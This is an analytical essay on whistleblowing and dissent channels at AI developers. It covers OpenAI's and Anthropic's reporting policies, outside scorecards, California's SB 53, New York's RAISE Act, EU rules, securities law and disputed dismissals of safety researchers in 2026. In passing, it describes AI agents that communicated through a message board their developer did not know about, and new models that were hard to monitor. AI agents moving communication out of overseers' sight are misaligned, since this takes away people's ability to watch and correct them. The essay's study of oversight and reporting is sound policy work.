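Aviation provides some evidence for sending reports to a body with no power to punish the people who file them. The FAA had already offered pilots limited immunity before NASA took over collecting their safety reports, so immunity alone doesn't explain why pilots came to trust the system. But NASA also removed pilots' names from the reports, and nobody has tested the effect of that separately from the change of recipient.

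The evidence for publishing dissent is only modest. Harrison reports that staff survey results at the FDA's drug evaluation centre improved after it made differing opinions much more visible. There was no comparison group, so something else could explain the improvement. The centre also requires decision-makers who reject a recommendation to explain why in a memo, which seems sensible whether or not it affects survey results.

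Independent panels, written answers, deadlines and appeals are plausible remedies, but there is little evidence on whether they lead to better decisions. The NRC already had a formal procedure in 1994, when most staff did not consider the climate favourable for using it, so a procedure alone doesn't create trust. Harrison found that the agency's managers would keep the programmes even if no decision ever changed as a result, because they valued giving staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable view for a public agency, but an AI company that wants accurate model cards would need to know whether the hearings changed decisions.

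A developer with several product teams could test whether a formal dissent procedure leads teams to disclose more of the faults they know about. Before each release, it could give a randomly chosen half of the teams a form for objecting to the draft model card, and require a manager outside the team to answer in writing within five days. Independent testers could then compare each team's bug tracker with its published card and count the serious faults missing from the card.

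## Reporting policies at AI companies, the law, and disputes over dismissals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes public its procedure for handling objections, including how many days each step should take. Until recently, AI companies published almost nothing similar. OpenAI released its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, and Anthropic released part of its own in December 2025. At that point, four of six major developers still published no policy or only fragments, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI had been campaigning for companies to publish their policies. One company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

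The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives eight developers marks out of ten for their reporting systems. Google received 4.9, OpenAI 4.8 and Anthropic 4.7. Meta received 2.2, and xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai received 1.0 or less. The marks depend partly on what each company was willing to reveal. Anthropic had no public policy at the time but described its system in a survey, whereas Z.ai declined to answer the questions. A zero can therefore mean that a company lacks a protection or that it did not say whether it has one.

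All eight companies scored zero on whether employees can appeal. The institute also scored how well companies protect staff who report the suppression of safety test results or the deception of outside evaluators. Anthropic and Google scored eight, and the other six, including OpenAI, scored zero. AIWI's *AI labs' internal channels*, a review of seven companies, likewise found wide differences in scope, protection from retaliation and the independence of the people who review reports.

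### OpenAI's two tracks

In its 2024 policy, OpenAI asked staff to report violations of the law or of company policy. In January 2026 it replaced this with the longer *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The new policy has a separate category for AI safety concerns, which count even if nobody has broken a law. OpenAI's examples include "misleading outputs that could cause harm", which clearly covers a model that invents court cases. The category probably doesn't cover a phantom jingle, which annoys people more than it harms them.

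| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A breach of law or company policy, or a health or safety risk at work | A good-faith concern that a product could harm customers, other people or society |
| Where to raise it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Ordinary work discussions, or Compliance or the Integrity Line if those don't suffice |
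| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | The Compliance team, with subject experts |
| What they decide | Whether somebody broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Deadlines | Acknowledgement in 2 business days, an update within 30 days | None given |
| Possible route to the board | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |
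| Appeal | None given | None given |

OpenAI states that its review of a safety concern is "not considered a formal investigation". One reason to treat safety concerns differently from reports of misconduct is that an investigator can establish whether someone forged an expense claim, but reasonable engineers may disagree about whether a 5% failure rate is acceptable.

The review is best suited to findings that never reached the person in charge. OpenAI's leaders didn't know in July 2026 that their agents had been using a message board, and they could have found out through a review of whether they had enough information. The review is less useful if the person in charge knows about a fault and wants to keep it quiet. Suppose a tester reports that a draft model card omits a 5% rate of invented citations, and Compliance learns that the head of product saw the figure and decided to leave it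 out. The right person has made the decision with the right information, so Compliance could close the case. It could also send the matter up to senior leaders or the board committee, but the policy doesn't require it to, and doesn't require anyone to decide whether customers should see the figure.

AIWI had reviewed the 2024 policy and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. OpenAI replied that it was already working on a revision. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the new version at least partly met eight of the 13, and called it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier developer. AIWI praised the larger role for the Compliance team, because the old policy had relied heavily on company lawyers, whose duty is to protect the company. It also praised the new deadlines, though OpenAI sets these only for misconduct.

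AIWI still found no way for someone who disagrees with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the board's safety committee. It was unsure how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and senior executives. Outside Europe, OpenAI doesn't promise to ask people who report concerns for consent before sharing details that could identify them. And because employers can fire most American technology workers without stating a reason, employees may not be able to enforce a company policy's promises in court.

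For these reasons, AIWI advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern inside the company. This is sensible advice for the employee, but it makes known limitations less likely to appear in the model card. An engineer who feels the need to hire a lawyer first will report late, and will probably not report anything less serious than a catastrophe.

### Anthropic's narrower policy

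Anthropic's published reporting policy covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including breaches that aren't illegal. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published by December 2025. An engineer who thought a risk report had left out evidence could use the published policy, but it wouldn't suit one who thought a model card had failed to disclose that the model invents citations. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes two more routes, an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The engineer could raise the invented citations in the forum, but a manager can ignore a suggestion more easily than a complaint.

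Anthropic employees can report anonymously through NAVEX, the hotline provider whose data Stubben and Welch studied. Their reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who approve the company's risk reports. A complaint that a risk report is misleading would therefore normally go to someone who had approved it. Under the policy, complaints about the officer's own behaviour go to Anthropic's president instead, but this helps only if the employee realises that a complaint about a risk report is also about the officer who approved it.

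Anthropic has promised to monitor and review how well its reporting channel works, which AIWI calls a first among frontier developers. AIWI's comparison of six companies found none that regularly published the number of reports or their outcomes. A count alone would be hard to interpret, as it has been in hotline records. It would be more useful to know how many safety concerns led a company to change a release or a document, and how long that took.

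### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. According to Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), it applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million face stricter rules.

Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* lists the law's main duties. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and post a report before they release a new frontier model. They must also send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

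SB 53 requires the report on a new model to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risks. But the law does not require a list of ordinary known limitations, so a developer could comply without mentioning that its model invents citations. Developers can also redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. A developer that does so must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material, and keep the original for five years.

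A risk is catastrophic under SB 53 if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a model gave the same bad medical advice in 60 hospitals and one patient died in each, a court might well treat the deaths as 60 incidents rather than one. The incident must also involve one of the dangers named in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control.

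Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* points out that developers don't have to update an assessment when they discover a new risk, or report a risk before it causes harm. In practice, the state will learn of a newly discovered risk only if an employee reports it.

### Whom California protects

California already had a strong general law against retaliation, which protects workers who report a breach of any law, whether to the government or inside the company. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a gap in that law. A company might release a model even though tests show it can give a criminal very effective help with a biological weapon. If no law forbade the release, the statute did not protect an employee who warned the government.

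California's *SB 53* partly closes this gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a reasonable belief that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Contracts can't prevent these reports. The list of recipients does not include journalists, customers or outside evaluators such as METR.

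The newer law covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." That clearly includes a biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge. It may not include an engineer who happens to find the same danger while speeding up the software, or a communications writer told to drop a paragraph from the system card. The older law would still protect the engineer and the writer if the company had broken a law.

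Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, covered employees have a right to use it to report catastrophic risks, and all employees most likely have a right to use it to report violations of law. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. AIWI could find neither commitment in OpenAI's 2026 policy, though OpenAI may do both in practice.

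Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. An early draft covered contractors, who do much of the testing and rating of models, as well as employees. But legislators also broadened the law in one respect, lowering the threshold from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

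The draft also protected staff who reported false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 keeps this protection indirectly. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a covered employee who reports one is reporting a violation of the law. This may be the most useful part of the statute for honest documentation, but there is no equivalent for statements about ordinary faults.

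### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act relies on New York's general labour law to protect staff. That law is broader than California's in that it covers employees who reasonably believe that a practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal and wouldn't cause a catastrophe.

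The European Union (EU) comes closest to requiring disclosure of ordinary known limitations. Under its AI Act, a company that supplies a general-purpose model must give businesses that build on it enough documentation to understand its "capabilities and limitations". But the annex that lists the minimum contents mostly covers items such as intended tasks, input formats and licences, and doesn't require failure rates. A developer could provide everything on the list without telling a law firm's software supplier that the model invents citations, though it would then be hard to argue that the supplier understood the model's limitations.

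Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, the code gives them between two and 15 days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on the harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching their duties under the Act.

EU law gives whistleblowers rights that most American employees lack, and OpenAI lists some of them in an appendix to its policy. An employee in Dublin may be protected for going to the press if the company and the authorities have failed to act in time, or if the public is in imminent danger. OpenAI also promises not to reveal that employee's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without consent, unless the law requires it. The policy gives neither assurance to a colleague in San Francisco who saw the same fault.

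In May 2025 US senators from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would protect people who report a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law, and would prevent companies from removing that protection by contract. Congress had not passed it as of January 2026, according to AIWI. Existing federal law protects whistleblowers industry by industry, with statutes for railway and food workers but none for AI workers.

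According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53, which includes such protections, in September 2025.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, which brought it under securities laws written to protect investors. Investors can sue if the offering document misstates an important fact or omits one it should have included. After the sale, the company must keep its descriptions of its main risks up to date.

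Investors can sue a company over an undisclosed software fault, as they did with Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2018 Google's staff discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed private profile data. Staff warned in an internal memo that disclosure would attract regulators. Alphabet told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed the investors' suit to proceed, reasoning that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

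A listed AI company therefore has to be careful about saying "our models may produce inaccurate outputs" if its own tests show that an important product often does. But the duty covers only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A fault that ruins one law firm's case may make no difference to the value of a very large company. Investors also need to know less than customers do. An investor may be satisfied with "errors could harm our reputation", while a customer wants to know how often the model gets a citation wrong.

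When a company goes public, its employees also gain new protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from retaliating against staff who report, even just to a supervisor, what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain other kinds of fraud. If managers tell investors that a failure rate is below 1% and a tester has measured 5%, the law could protect the tester for telling the manager so, but it would not protect the tester for saying only that the model card was too vague.

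Another law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers larger compensation and also pays rewards for information that leads to large penalties. But AIWI warns that the Supreme Court has limited the act's protection against retaliation to people who report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so an employee who tells only a manager doesn't qualify. This gives staff a reason to go to the SEC early, even though the company might prefer a chance to correct the card first.

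A stock market listing can also make employees who own shares more tempted to stay silent, because bad news about a model can lower the share price the same day.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of the current interest in these laws dates from May 2024, when journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a restrictive agreement or lose shares they had already earned. The agreement would have barred them from criticising the company for life, even if they relied only on public facts. OpenAI apologised, promised to drop the terms, and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

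The threat of losing shares could deter former employees even if OpenAI never carried it out. If a former employee with $1 million in shares saw only a 5% chance of losing them over a critical post, the expected loss would be $50,000, which few people would accept to tell the public about a weakness in a model.

The following month, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to drop such agreements and to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also wanted to be free to go public if that route failed. Lawyers for whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI's agreements broke the agency's rules. OpenAI pointed out that it already had an anonymous hotline, opened that April. The company published its first whistleblowing policy four months after the letter.

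### A dismissal in January 2026 and a warning about deadlines

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a vice president who worked on product policy. The Wall Street Journal reported that the executive had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and doubted that OpenAI could keep it away from teenagers. OpenAI said it had dismissed the executive for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that the decision had nothing to do with any issue the executive had raised. The executive denied discriminating against anyone.

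An outsider can't tell who is right. The executive lost the job after disagreeing with the company, but many people disagree with their employers, and some of them also commit misconduct. It would help to know how OpenAI treated others who faced a similar complaint but had not opposed a product. That information is in personnel files, which the company has good reasons not to publish.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, describes a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI on October 29. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that months before the Hugging Face breach, two employees had told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned these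 warnings when it answered an earlier letter on August 31.

If the account is accurate, it is the clearest example of a frontier developer putting a launch date ahead of an internal warning. It would also mean that OpenAI's timeline, which starts in late May, left out some of what people at the company knew. But the account is third-hand, and the employees' exact words matter because a general complaint about monitoring would be harder to act on than a report that agents were already communicating with each other.

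### The three researchers dismissed in October 2026

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, one of OpenAI's outside reviewers. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three published a joint letter on October 8. Each also gave a separate account. The table draws on the letter, these accounts and Koch (2026), *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by whistleblower advocates including Koch, who runs AIWI.

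| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | The contact was part of work on an agreement between companies, and Balesni removed sensitive details first |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI had given Wang access for recruiting and had not removed it when asked; Wang opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes |

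OpenAI, however, said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face breach. It had not published the specific violations.

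Later reports added a possible explanation. According to Constantin, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, the other nonprofit that had investigated the breach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected them of leaking model designs. The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside OpenAI and were not the source of a September article about how hard it is to monitor GPT-6 Astra.

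If the reports about Signal are right, OpenAI may have had grounds for discipline regardless of what the messages contained. Its policy lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct, along with mishandling restricted data. Disappearing messages also destroy the evidence that could have settled the dispute, because neither an investigator nor the researcher can prove whether a deleted message contained a model design.

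OpenAI's account would be more convincing if the company produced a written rule, dated before the chats, on what an employee assigned to METR could share and through what channels. Evidence that OpenAI had dismissed people for similar chats with friends or recruiters would also support its account. If it had tolerated such chats, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing. The lawmakers have asked what the three shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI has dismissed others who raised safety concerns. They requested answers by November 13.

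The researchers' legal position is also unclear. SB 53 protects reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, and neither METR nor Redwood Research is an authority. OpenAI's promise about external reporting covers reports to regulators, law enforcement and legislators. The researchers would have a better claim if they had raised a danger internally and could show that OpenAI dismissed them for doing so.

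A disputed dismissal can make other employees more careful even if they don't know who is right. An evaluator depends on its contact inside the company to explain which records exist and what they mean. In 2025, METR's question about training pressure led Anthropic to check again and correct a wrong answer. A contact who fears that one misjudged message could end their career will answer only the question asked. OpenAI could reduce that fear with little effort by giving each contact written permission to share certain kinds of information through a channel that keeps a record.

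### How far confidentiality should go

OpenAI has good reasons to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Details of a model's design can be very valuable to a competitor or a foreign government. The Institute for Law & AI adds that an employee who publishes evidence of a dangerous ability could help others reproduce it. A law that protected every disclosure would also let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of that rival's engineers.

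These arguments justify controlling where information goes, but not keeping it from everyone outside the company. Federal law already makes this distinction for trade secrets. Since 2016, employees have had immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. Here too, the immunity doesn't cover dangers that break no law.

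Most known limitations aren't trade secrets. A developer can tell customers that its model invents 5% of its citations without explaining how it trained the model. Problems with monitoring a model can be harder to disclose. If a new training method makes a model's reasoning difficult to read, an evaluator may need to know about the method to judge how serious the problem is, but the method may be the company's most valuable secret. METR's staff have seen such details at Anthropic under agreements that control what they publish. AIWI offers a more limited option that lets employees anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

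A less obvious reason for confidentiality is that it protects candour inside teams. Engineers share early worries in chat channels, and many turn out to be wrong. If they expected those worries to appear in a newspaper, they might stop writing them down, as General Motors' engineers learned to avoid the word "defect". A company can fairly ask its staff not to publish half-finished discussions. But testers need to be able to record concerns without fearing either publicity or an investigation. Confidentiality rules help only with publicity, and staff who expect the company to search their phones may also stop writing things down.
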